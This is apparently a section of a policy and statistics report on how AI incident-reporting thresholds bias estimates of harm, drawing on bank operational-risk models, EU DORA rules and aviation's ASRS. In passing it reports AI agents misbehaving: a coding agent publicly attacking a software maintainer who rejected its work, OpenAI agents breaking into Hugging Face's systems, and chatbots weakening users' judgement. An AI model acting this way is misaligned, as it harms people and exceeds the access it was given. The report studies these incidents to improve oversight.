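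They assumed lognormal severity, which means that the logarithms of the losses follow a normal distribution, and a Poisson number of losses each year. The spread of the logarithms, σ, was either 1 or 2, with 2 giving the heavier tail. The average number of losses above the threshold ran from one in a century to a million a year, and the share of losses below it from zero to 70 percent. They then compared three ways of fitting the data:

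- The "unbiased" model uses the conditional density and the frequency correction.
- The "naive" model fits an ordinary lognormal to the reported losses and takes their number as the true frequency.
- The "shifted" model fits a lognormal to the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold, and also leaves the frequency uncorrected.

With unlimited data the unbiased model gives the true quantile, so any error in the other two comes from mishandling the threshold. The naive model underestimated the quantile in every realistic case. With σ at 1 the error reached about 35 percent as more losses went missing, and with σ at 2 it could exceed 50 percent when the bank reported ten or more losses a year. The shifted model usually overestimated the quantile because it makes losses too large, although it also makes them too few. Its overestimate reached as much as 100 percent with σ at 1, but its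 error was nearly always within 10 percent with σ at 2.

To test a limited sample, Luo and colleagues also simulated four years of losses for one bank. The true distribution had a log-mean of 3 and a σ of 2, with an average of 20 losses a year. The threshold excluded the smallest 10 percent, leaving 62 reported losses. They calculated the quantile twice, first from the best-fitting parameters and then allowing for uncertainty about those parameters.

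| Model | 0.999 quantile from the best-fitting parameters | 0.999 quantile allowing for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 18,000 | 51,000 |
| Shifted | 22,000 | 32,000 |
| Naive | 8,400 | 12,000 |

With the best-fitting parameters, the naive model gives a capital requirement less than half that of the unbiased model. Allowing for uncertainty in those parameters nearly triples the unbiased figure. Applied to the distribution that generated the losses, a standard approximation for heavy-tailed sums puts the true quantile at about 50,000. A bank that corrected properly for the threshold but relied on the best-fitting parameters would have held little more than a third of the capital it needed.

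One simulated history can't show how often this happens, though the paper reports that the same ordering was typical of its other tests. The result supports the defenders on bias, since modelling the threshold is clearly better than ignoring it. It also weakens any claim that the correction makes the record nearly as good as a complete one. The bank had 62 losses with a tenth of the total missing, whereas the forecaster in the running example has 32 reports with 97 percent missing.

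### Discarding small events on purpose

The peaks-over-threshold method, from the branch of statistics called extreme value theory, estimates the tail by deliberately setting small incidents aside. The analyst picks a high level u, keeps the losses above it, and studies the excess y = X − u. Shevchenko gives the result on which the method rests: under quite general conditions, as u rises, the distribution of the excess approaches a generalised Pareto distribution,

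P(X − u ≤ y | X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential distribution. Many different severity distributions have tails of this form, so the analyst needn't know what the rest of the distribution looks like. The variance is infinite if ξ is 1/2 or more, and the mean is also infinite if ξ is 1 or more. Shevchenko cites an analysis of losses from many banks that found ξ to be 1 or more in some lines of business.

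In the running example the fit is exact. With u at the reporting threshold of $10,000, ξ is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and β is about $6,667. The chance that a reported loss exceeds $1 million is then 100^(−1.5), or one in a thousand, and with 32 reports a year such a loss should occur about once in 32 years. The calculation never uses the $1,000 minimum, and it gives the same answer whether the 32 reports came from 32 incidents, 1,000 or 31,600. Forecasting catastrophic losses this way therefore doesn't require the total number of incidents, which a per-payment record omits. This is why the last column of the earlier table does not have the problem that affects the other columns.

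There is also some evidence that including small losses can distort estimates of extreme ones. In *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2018) simulated bank losses, drawing a third from a lognormal distribution and the rest from a Burr distribution, a flexible family with a Pareto-like tail. The extreme losses came from the Burr distribution. But a single Burr distribution fitted to all the losses above a low threshold tended to predict the tail less well than a model that joined a lognormal body to a separate generalised Pareto tail, because the many moderate losses had shifted the Burr parameters towards fitting the middle.

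The method's weak point is the choice of u. If u is too low, the approximation fails, and if it is too high, there are hardly any losses left to fit. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014) warns that standard tests may offer little help, so analysts may end up choosing u by looking at graphs. Shevchenko notes that convergence to the generalised Pareto form is so slow for some distributions that the estimates may be inaccurate. A reporting threshold of $10,000 makes part of the choice in advance, because an analyst can later raise u above that figure but can never lower it below. The method therefore shows that a forecaster of the tail would lose little without data on small harms, but it gives no statistical reason to refuse that data.

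### Cost and the Basel thresholds

The reasons for excluding minor harms are practical. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper investigation takes ten working days. The 32 large incidents would occupy one investigator for a little over a year, and all 1,000 would take about 40 years. An agency with a fixed staff could either investigate the 32 or process short forms on all 1,000. The forms on minor harms would contain more guesses and more complaints that turn out to have nothing to do with AI, which a forecaster would have to separate from the real incidents.

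Bank supervisors weighed the same burdens and let banks record only losses above a minimum. Under Basel II, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, let large banks calculate capital from their own loss models. Its *Advanced Measurement Approaches* required each bank to have an appropriate minimum for collecting losses, "for example €10,000", which could vary between banks and lines of business. The committee's *Standardised approach*, in effect since January 2023, sets the minimum at €20,000. National supervisors may raise it to €100,000 for larger banks' calculations of average annual losses.

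*Operational Risk*, draft guidance from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, became final in 2011. It says that some banks set high thresholds to avoid cluttering their databases with immaterial events, while others set low ones to learn more about their losses. Under the guidance, a bank may weigh the cost of collecting small losses against the benefit, but ideally it should have statistical evidence that the losses below its threshold make no material difference to its capital. The guidance says that €10,000 was only an example, and that supervisors would not accept a bank adopting it without further analysis. It suggests that retail banking may need a lower threshold because small losses are frequent there.

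Recording a loss takes work. Under the current standard, a bank must record when the event occurred, when the bank discovered it and when it entered the accounts, along with any money recovered and a description of the causes. The detail should be proportionate to the size of the loss. Banks must also have a process for independently reviewing the data's completeness and accuracy. Doing all this for every disputed card payment would be hard. A higher threshold makes careful checking practical, though an AI agency would still have to use the time saved to do it.

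A threshold doesn't remove the need to track small losses. The Basel Committee gives the example of an event that costs a bank €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next. The €23,000 total is above the minimum, so the bank must include the event. It can do that only if it kept track of the first €16,000. AI harms that build up over many months, such as an uncorrected billing error, would raise the same difficulty.

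Data from banks suggest that a supervisor interested in total losses could ignore most records and still capture most of the money. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses, worth €59.6 billion, submitted by 119 banks. Only 171,882 of these losses, or 1.6 percent, were €20,000 or more, but they accounted for €53.7 billion, or 90 percent of the money. The 20 largest alone came to €17.6 billion.

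The proportion depends on the kind of business. Losses of €20,000 or more made up only 55 percent of the total amount lost at the nine banks from Brazil and India, compared with 95 percent in Europe. The overall figure of 90 percent may also be a little high, since banks with collection thresholds of their own would have had few small losses to submit. In the running example, which uses an invented exponent, the reported incidents account for just 32 percent of the harm. American supervisors would be unlikely to accept such a threshold from a bank, because banks may leave out small losses under Federal Reserve guidance only if the threshold captures "substantially all the dollar value". Nobody has shown that AI harms meet that condition at any threshold.

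The same guidance describes a simple fix for banks that know the total of their small losses. They estimate the risk from the large losses and add the average annual total of the small ones, with no need for a frequency correction. In the running example, they would add about $2.05 million a year. A bank can often find the total in its accounts, because the bank itself lost the money. AI harms fall on many people and firms, and no common ledger contains their total.

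### When every harm grows

Forecasters usually want to know whether things are getting worse, and a truncated record can mislead them about this even when the correction has worked well in the past. Suppose every harm in the running example grows by half while the number of incidents stays at 1,000. The smallest harm is now $1,500, and the chance that a harm exceeds $10,000 rises from 0.0316 to (1,500/10,000)^1.5, or 0.0581. The number of reports rises from about 32 to about 58, an increase of 84 percent.

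The average reported harm stays at $30,000 because it depends only on the threshold and the exponent. The old large harms have grown, but new harms just above $10,000 have joined them, and in a Pareto distribution the two effects cancel exactly. A forecaster would see many more incidents of the same average size and conclude that AI systems were failing more often. If the forecaster applied the frequency correction with the old $1,000 minimum, they would infer about 1,840 incidents with a total harm of $5.5 million. In fact there were still 1,000 incidents, with a total harm of $4.5 million.

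More data would not help. For any amount x above the threshold, the expected number of losses larger than x is λ(x₀/x)^α, so the record can be used to estimate λx₀^α but not λ and x₀ separately. Multiplying every harm by 1.5 has the same effect on the record as multiplying the number of incidents by 1.84. If harms were lognormal, multiplying them by 1.5 would raise the average reported harm as well as the number of reports, which would help the forecaster tell the two changes apart.

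Defenders have a good answer if the growth comes from inflation. The Federal Reserve guidance has banks adjust old losses for the general price level where they can, and *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* supplies a likelihood for thresholds that change. That likelihood divides each loss's probability density by the chance of exceeding the threshold that applied at the time, measured in constant prices. If prices had risen by half, a $10,000 threshold would equal $6,667 at the old prices. The chance of exceeding $6,667 under the old distribution is 0.0581, and dividing 58 reports by it gives the correct total of about 1,000 incidents. A legislature could also require the threshold to rise with prices each year.

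That answer fails if harms grow because people trust AI systems with more valuable work. No price index tracks the stakes of the tasks people give AI agents, and without an outside measure the forecaster can't tell how far to move the threshold.

Defenders can still say that the confusion doesn't matter to anyone who cares only about the tail. Losses above $1 million become 84 percent more frequent whether each harm grows by half or the number of incidents grows by 84 percent. An insurer covering only such losses would charge the same premium in either case. But a regulator would care a great deal, because the remedy for frequent failures is more reliable systems, while for costlier ones it may be a limit on what people let those systems control.

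### When the wrong distribution fits

Correcting the count also requires the right family of distributions, and the reported losses may not show which family that is. Hadley, Joe and Nolde tested this with simulated losses from a Burr distribution, averaging 100 a year. The threshold hid only the smallest 2.5 percent. They generated ten histories and examined each after 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 years, so every test used roughly a thousand losses or more. Each time, they fitted several families by conditional likelihood and applied a modified Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the upper tail and rejects a family when its fitted curve is too far from the data.

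The test accepted the lognormal, which was the wrong family, in 39 of the 50 trials. The five trials from each history share most of their data, so the 50 are not independent and the exact proportion means little. The two families imply very different extreme losses. With the parameters that Hadley and colleagues chose, the Burr distribution has a tail exponent of 0.84 and therefore an infinite mean, while a lognormal always has a finite one. The test did have some power to reject wrong families, since it accepted a Weibull distribution, whose tail is lighter still, only twice. It accepted the lognormal 45 times out of 50 for losses from a second process, and never for the mixture of lognormal and Burr losses.

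The paper attributes the errors largely to truncation. A distribution with a fairly light tail can imitate a heavy-tailed one if most of its probability lies below the threshold, because only its upper end then has to match the data. Fitting by conditional likelihood permits this because it doesn't limit how many losses the fitted curve places below the threshold. The resulting estimates of both the tail and the number of losses may be poor. When the best-fitting family was chosen each year, the paper's forecasts of the 99.9 percent quantile sometimes swung wildly from one year to the next. The paper suggests that such instability may have contributed to the Basel Committee's decision to stop letting banks use their own models to set capital for operational risk.

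One defence is to rule out any fit that implies too many missing losses. Hadley and colleagues reject a distribution family if it puts more than half of all losses below the threshold. This is sensible when few losses are missing, as in their simulations, but it would reject the correct fit in the running example, where 97 percent of losses are below the threshold. Luo and colleagues consider it impractical to fit a distribution when more than 60 percent of losses are missing, and Shevchenko advises "extreme caution" when the proportion is large. Banks often have this problem, since more than 98 percent of the losses in the 2008 exercise were under €20,000.

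A forecaster of the tail can avoid choosing between lognormal and Burr by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution. The test accepted it in all 50 trials with Burr losses, although this isn't strong evidence because the test is easy to pass. The number of small incidents is still unknown. To estimate it, the BIS guidance suggests that a bank might try to collect every loss below its threshold for a limited period and compare the result with its accounts. An AI regulator could similarly ask a few large companies to log every harm for one month in each year. The forecaster would then have a measured value of 1 − F(d) for those companies, and the regulator wouldn't have to handle reports of small harms for the other eleven months.

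## The case for recording every harm with its size

An AI regulator could ask companies to log every harm all year instead of for only one month. In the running example, it would then receive 1,000 reports, each with an amount, compared with 32 under a $10,000 threshold. Some arguments for such a record depend on the size of every loss, while others require only a count or a good description of what went wrong.

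### Totals without a model

If a database records the size of every loss, the total harm is the sum of those losses, and the average is that sum divided by the number of incidents. The forecaster doesn't have to correct for a threshold, guess the smallest harm or choose between a lognormal and a Burr distribution. The total and average for the past year are correct even if the losses follow no standard distribution.

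A forecast for next year still needs a model, because last year may not have included the rare huge loss that a heavy tail eventually produces. But the model can be fitted to far more data. With 1,000 losses, if the estimated exponent is within one standard error of the true value, the estimated average harm is between about $2,830 and $3,210, compared with about $2,300 to $5,350 with 32 reports.

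A complete record also solves the problem in the case where every harm grew by half. The file would hold 1,000 incidents before and after the change, and the average harm would rise from $3,000 to $4,500. A regulator could see that failures had become more costly but not more frequent.

Whatever the law requires, any record of harms will leave out some small ones, because somebody has to notice each harm and trace it to an AI system. A customer who overpays by $40 because of a chatbot's wrong answer may never find out. An agency that abolished its threshold would in practice have a lower, unwritten one, which would probably vary from company to company.

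The position of the floor matters a great deal if small harms are plentiful. In the version of the running example where losses start at $100 and total $9.5 million, a file with a floor of $1,000 would hold 32 percent of the harm, and one with a floor of $10,000 would hold 10 percent. Each tenfold cut in the lowest recorded loss brings in about 32 times as many reports and about three times as much harm. If losses continued down to $10 in the same pattern, the total would be about $30 million, and the file that stopped at $100 would hold just under a third of it. With an exponent above 1, total harm has no definite value until somebody says how small a harm counts. (With an exponent below 1, the largest losses dominate and the floor hardly matters.)

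Real harms can't follow a single Pareto curve down to zero, and a record with a low reporting threshold would show where they depart from it. But the agency has to state that threshold, d. If a file is described as complete but misses many harms below about $500, it is a truncated record with an unknown threshold, and the standard correction for truncation can't be applied without d.

### Small harms that are large together

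Gathering small harms may also reveal a large problem that nobody would see in any one of them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested this on a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew the criteria from AI law and from rules on disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and bank computer failures. An assessor works through eight questions:

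1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of control? If so, the assessor escalates it at once, even if nobody has come to harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does its severity reach 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
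6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Does irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss expose a fault that other systems or countries share?

The outcome is to escalate the incident, to issue an alert, or to discard it as needing no international response. Gomez and colleagues put ten incidents through the questions, with these results:

| Outcome | Incidents |
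|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting; an AI company's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

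Assessors escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm only because question 4 let them group small events that they would not have escalated individually. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, and millions of images 4 or 5. For the psychological harm, they cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

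However, neither case reached level 4 for any single kind of harm on the version of the severity scale with numerical definitions. Both scored 3 for several kinds, and the scale has no way to add these scores up, so the assessors seem to have relied on their own judgement when they decided to escalate. Gomez and colleagues also devised the criteria they were testing, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. The exercise shows that judging incidents one by one can miss a serious harm, but ten chosen cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

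The research group AI Forensics measured the flow of Grok images, and OpenAI estimated the share of its users at risk. Nobody discovered these two harms in a file of individual reports, and neither figure includes the size of any single harm. The two cases therefore support counting small harms more directly than they support measuring each one.

### Harm with no beginning or end

Distress among chatbot users is also hard to divide into incidents. Gomez and colleagues call it a "standing condition", a mild harm that continues across a large population with no clear start or finish and no single event. Their second example is an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 showed severe potential for "disempowerment", meaning roughly that the model could weaken a user's own judgement or control. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

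A complete record has one row per incident, but it's unclear what should count as one incident here. If 500,000 people show signs of crisis each week, the total over a year could be anywhere from 500,000 to 26 million different people. Someone who shows signs in ten different weeks could count as one incident or ten. How incidents are counted affects both frequency and average severity, as it did when editors combined several events in one entry.

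The size of each harm is harder still to establish. Some of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot, and Gomez and colleagues say nobody can tell whether the harm in a single interaction would have occurred anyway. OpenAI's figure counts people with risk factors, whom the chatbot may have harmed, helped or not affected. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would have to compare groups of people, for instance before and after a change to the model. That would give a total for the group but not the size of the harm to each person.

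Reporting rules built around events also work badly for a harm that never stops. Such a harm always affects several countries, so a rule that treats this as a trigger is either permanently triggered or has to exclude the harm altogether. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies monitor the rate and report abnormal changes, much as banks compare fraud losses with a baseline and act when they exceed a set tolerance. Before companies could set a sensible tolerance, they would first have to agree on categories, because OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap without matching. They would then need continuous measurements, since the published figures come from one-off studies.

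### Adding together incidents with the same cause

Where small harms do come as separate events, European financial law already requires firms to add some of them up. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) fills in the details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which covers computer failures and cyberattacks at banks and other financial firms. A firm must report only "major" incidents, but it must treat lesser ones as a single major incident if they meet three conditions:

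- At least two have occurred within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Except for microenterprises and certain others, firms must check for such groups every month. The regulation's stated reason is that repeated incidents can indicate serious weaknesses in how a firm manages its risks.

Suppose one software fault causes six outages of a bank's payment service in five months. Each outage affects a different 30,000 customers and costs €20,000, and none meets any of DORA's thresholds. Together they affect 180,000 customers and cost €120,000, which exceeds two of the thresholds, 100,000 customers and €100,000. Because payments are also a critical service, the bank must report the outages.

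The bank can apply the rule only if it has logged every outage and its effects. The supervisor doesn't get that log, because *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires firms to provide the information "in an aggregated form". That may be enough for a supervisor looking for weak systems, but a forecaster would see six incidents as one, with six times their average severity, and would never see small, unrelated incidents. *Recurring incidents* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) contains a similar rule that adds up the financial losses from related failures at cloud, data centre and online platform providers.

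AI law has no working equivalent. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to harm from "a single incident", and Gomez and colleagues find no provision there for adding incidents together. New York's law uses the same test, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The EU's AI Act refers to harm that can spread at scale but sets out no method for detecting it.

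Copying DORA would solve only part of the problem, because its rule works within one firm. If a fault in a widely used model costs 40 companies $6,000 each, the total is $240,000, but no company has a second incident to add to its own, and the developer may have heard from none of them. Only somebody who receives reports from all 40 can find the connection. This seems to be the best reason for reporting small harms to a central agency. To find the connection, the agency would need to know the model and the likely cause at least as much as the amount.

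### Near misses and smaller models

Some proposals would also record events that did no damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it caused harm or could have done so, a broader category than the federal control near miss. Recording such events can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place six weeks earlier. The United pilots reported their mistake to the company, which warned its other pilots but had no means of warning other airlines.

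Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, finds a similar gap in AI. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief also calls for independent investigation of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, rules on what data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for early, candid reports. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check that they had done so, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

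None of these recommendations concerns the size of the harm. They are meant to help people find and fix faults, and a near miss has no loss to enter in any case. One of the ten stress-test incidents shows the difficulty. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where they obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rate the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. If a forecaster entered the 5, the severity distribution would include a catastrophe that never happened. If the forecaster entered the 2, nobody would see why the event mattered. A useful record would need separate columns for actual and potential harm, and only the first could go into an estimate of severity. (Whether frequent near misses also make disasters more likely is a separate question.)

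Even with near misses included, the frontier laws would leave out models below their computing threshold. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to an AI agent's danger, and that regulators should look at its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They point out that University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models, running locally, to power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a model that anyone can download often can't see what users do with it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the companies that build on models and deploy them.

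This would capture harms that no change to the severity threshold could. However, Matias and Zhang also observe that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so an analyst might be unable to add the new reports together.

### The cost of reading everything

A large number of minor reports can make the serious ones hard to find. Suppose a screening program correctly flags 90 percent of serious reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of minor ones. If 32 of 1,000 reports are serious, it will flag about 77, of which 29 are serious. If 32 of 31,600 are serious, it will flag about 1,600, including the same 29, and staff will find one serious report in every 55 they open. Recording the size of each loss lets staff read the largest first, but this helps only if the first estimate is roughly right.

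Aviation shows that an agency can cope with many small reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it and NASA runs it. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received 106,087 reports in 2023, about 408 each working day. Two analysts screen every report within five working days, then choose which need fuller study. Fewer than 20 percent enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. By the end of 2023, the system had received nearly 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

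Reynard, writing as the system's director in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, says that reports which seemed "trivial in isolation" later helped to reveal an important underlying problem. The staff could not tell whether a report was trivial when it arrived, because its value might depend on later reports, so they would not have wanted anyone to remove the minor ones in advance.

Aviation analysts read accounts that somebody chose to write, but software can produce harm faster than anyone can describe it. When it does, an automatic count is the only practical record. At 6,700 images an hour, and one minute to review each image, it would take about 112 reviewers working without a break to keep up.

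For other incidents, an agency could reduce the work by keeping the form short and leaving the evidence with the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that existing AI databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, that could explain why it failed. It recommends that developers and deployers keep such records and give them to investigators on request. Matias and Zhang also want better infrastructure to make reporting cheaper. Under either proposal, someone must still do the work of establishing how much harm each incident did, which may require following up with the victim months later.

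### The price of candour

A company that describes its own failures in detail creates evidence that a regulator or a plaintiff could use against it. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, which would protect developers that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly proposed shielding companies from legal liability arising from their reports.

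ASRS shows what such protection can involve. The FAA first ran a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots and others were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to take over. Reynard distinguishes two promises. "Use immunity" means the FAA won't use a report against the person who sent it, and "transactional immunity" means the person escapes the penalty for the violation itself. He considers the first essential and thinks a system might succeed without the second. The FAA does waive penalties, but only if the violation was inadvertent, the person has had no finding against them in the previous five years, and they send their report within ten days.

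The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. ASRS forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and keeps them out of its own database. The database therefore lacks the most severe events, just as records kept under an AI reporting threshold lack the least severe, and nobody could use it to estimate a full severity distribution. A safe harbour for AI would probably need a similar limit, since few legislatures would excuse a company for a death because it had filed a prompt report. The agency would then receive candid reports on small harms and guarded reports on large ones, and differences between them would partly reflect what companies' lawyers had allowed them to disclose.

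Confidentiality can also remove details that a forecaster needs. Until 1995, according to the FAA, ASRS deleted the make and model of the aircraft from its records, so nobody could use them to compare aircraft types. AI reports that left out the model's name would be just as useless for comparing models, and would also lack the main clue that 40 separate losses came from a single fault.

### Learning is different from counting

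Proposals to collect minor AI incidents often use ASRS as a model, but its operators don't claim that its reports show how common incidents are. NASA writes in its case for confidential reporting that voluntary reports "cannot be considered a representative sample of the underlying population of events". The FAA advises that the data generally shouldn't be used to find distributions or trends, though they may be very good for identifying hazards. One reason it gives is that people may decide whether to report an event based on how severe it seems, which would make the probability of reporting depend on the event's size.

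The reports set a minimum. People reported 34,404 cases of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, and the true number was probably much higher. That may be enough for a safety official deciding whether overshooting is a problem, but a forecaster estimating the average harm needs to know how many cases are missing and how they differ from the reported ones.

Changes in the reporting system can look like changes in safety. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 1 percent of the annual ASRS intake to about 10 percent in 2010 and 2011, around the time controllers were getting a new reporting programme. Direct reports later fell well below that peak. If a safe harbour for AI raised the share of small harms that companies report from 10 percent to 50 percent, the 968 small incidents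 in the running example would produce 484 reports instead of 97, with no change in the harm.

NASA surveyed airline pilots to get what GAO's *Aviation Safety* calls "statistically reliable estimates of risks and trends". Surveyors can ask a chosen sample of pilots about everything that happened to them, whether or not they would have reported it. But the survey proved difficult, and a National Academies committee recommended against using its public data to calculate rates or trends.

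Flight recorders come closer to a complete record. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that airlines can collect recorder data from every flight by a properly equipped aircraft, so the data don't depend on a pilot's decision to report. But the data can't show what the pilot intended, which a written account can explain.

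AI developers could use their systems' logs to count conversations or agent actions of a given kind and to measure exposure, but the logs seldom show what happened to people afterwards. Gomez and colleagues call this a "detection asymmetry" because developers can see the dangerous event but often can't tell whether it led to harm, and those who could assess the harm can't see the event. Recording the size of every harm would require linking the developer's logs to bank, hospital and court records that the developer has no right to see.

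## The case for counting small harms and describing only large ones

Recording the size of every harm is hard mainly because somebody has to find out what happened to each victim. One compromise is to drop that requirement for small harms. With a threshold of $10,000, a company would file a full report on each larger loss and send the regulator a count of the rest at the end of the year. In the running example, the regulator would receive 32 reports and a count of 968, which together form a per-loss record in the strict sense.

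### What the count adds to the likelihood

Let n be the number of incidents and m the number above the threshold d. Each of the m large losses contributes its density, f(xᵢ), to the likelihood. For a small loss the record shows only that the loss was at most d, so it contributes F(d), the chance of that happening. Hadley and colleagues give the resulting likelihood for censored data:

L = [F(d)]^(n−m) × ∏ f(xᵢ)

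Multiplying and dividing by [1 − F(d)]^m separates what the count contributes from what the large losses contribute:

L = { [F(d)]^(n−m) × [1 − F(d)]^m } × ∏ { f(xᵢ) / [1 − F(d)] }

The product on the right is the conditional likelihood that a forecaster would use with a per-payment record. The expression in the left-hand braces comes from the count and is largest when F(d) equals the share of incidents that were small. In the running example, a curve that fitted the 32 large losses well but put only half of all incidents below $10,000 would score very badly, because the true share is 97 percent.

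Counting small harms should also make it harder to mistake the wrong family of distributions for the right one, as happened with the lognormal in the earlier tests, because the count limits how much of a curve's probability can lie below the threshold.

### Two thousand simulated samples

Hadley and colleagues ran a simulation to measure how much the count helps. They generated 2,000 samples, each with 14 years of losses from a Burr distribution at an average of 100 a year. They set the cut-off to hide the smallest 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 percent of losses. At each level they fitted a Burr distribution twice, once with no information about the hidden losses and once with only their number, and used each fit to estimate the share of losses below the cut-off.

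| True share below the cut-off | Average estimate without the count (standard deviation) | Average estimate with the count (standard deviation) | Samples in which both fits converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.027 (0.016) | 0.025 (0.004) | 1,967 |
| 0.05 | 0.072 (0.085) | 0.050 (0.006) | 1,779 |
| 0.10 | 0.206 (0.234) | 0.100 (0.008) | 1,263 |
| 0.20 | 0.398 (0.287) | 0.200 (0.011) | 860 |

When a fifth of the losses were hidden, estimates of the missing share from the truncated data averaged about twice the true value and varied enormously between samples. A bank that believed 39.8 percent of its losses were missing would multiply its number of reported losses by 1.66 instead of 1.25, and so overestimate its total number of losses by a third.

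The good results with the count are not very surprising, because an analyst could get nearly the same answer by dividing the number of small losses by the total. If 20 percent of 1,400 losses are small on average, chance alone gives the observed share a standard deviation of 0.011, which is the figure in the table, and the other rows match in the same way. The simulation mainly shows how poorly this share can be estimated from truncated data.

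The design also favours both methods because it fits only the correct family, Burr, whereas real analysts don't know which family is correct. The averages exclude every sample in which either fit failed to converge, which was 1,140 of the 2,000 at the 20 percent cut-off. The comparison covers only the missing share, so it doesn't show how much the count improves a forecast of extreme losses.

Hadley and colleagues recommend that banks record how many losses fall below the reporting threshold, so that analysts can treat the data as censored. This count would also be a better basis for rejecting implausible fits than the paper's 50 percent rule of thumb.

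### A sharper estimate, if the curve holds

In the running example, 97 percent of the losses are below the threshold, far more than in any of these simulations. Poudyal and Brazauskas derive the variance of the estimated Pareto exponent for per-loss data. With no upper limit on losses, and with p standing for the chance that a loss exceeds the threshold, it is approximately

(α²/n) / [p + p(ln p)²/(1 − p)]

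The first term in the square brackets comes from the sizes of the large losses, and the second comes from the count. When p is 0.0316, the terms are about 0.03 and 0.39, so the count provides more than nine tenths of the information about the exponent. Adding the count reduces the standard error from about 0.27 to about 0.07.

| Record | Standard error of the exponent | Inferred mean harm, one standard error either way | Average wait for a loss above $1 million |
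|---|---|---|---|
| Per-payment | 0.27 | $2,300 to $5,350 | 9 to 110 years |
| Per-loss | 0.07 | $2,750 to $3,340 | 19 to 52 years |
| Complete | 0.05 | $2,830 to $3,210 | 23 to 44 years |

By this measure, a count of the small incidents is nearly as useful as 968 individual reports of them. But the calculation assumes that a single Pareto curve runs down to $1,000 and that the forecaster knows it starts there. Without an assumed curve, the forecaster knows only that each small incident cost between $1,000 and $10,000, so total harm could be anything from $1.9 million to $10.6 million.

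A wrong count is also more dangerous than no count. Suppose companies log only 484 of the 968 small incidents. The best-fitting exponent drops to about 1.24, and the forecaster expects a loss above $1 million every ten years instead of every 32. The calculated standard error is still about 0.07, so the forecast looks precise. The 32 large losses alone would give an exponent of 1.5, but their standard error is 0.27, so they have too little weight in the combined fit to correct the error. A forecaster who cares only about the tail might do better to estimate the exponent from the large losses and use the count for frequency.

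The count is very useful for estimating frequency. The total stays at 1,000 if every harm grows by half, but rises to about 1,840 if incidents become 84 percent more common. These two cases cannot be told apart in a per-payment record.

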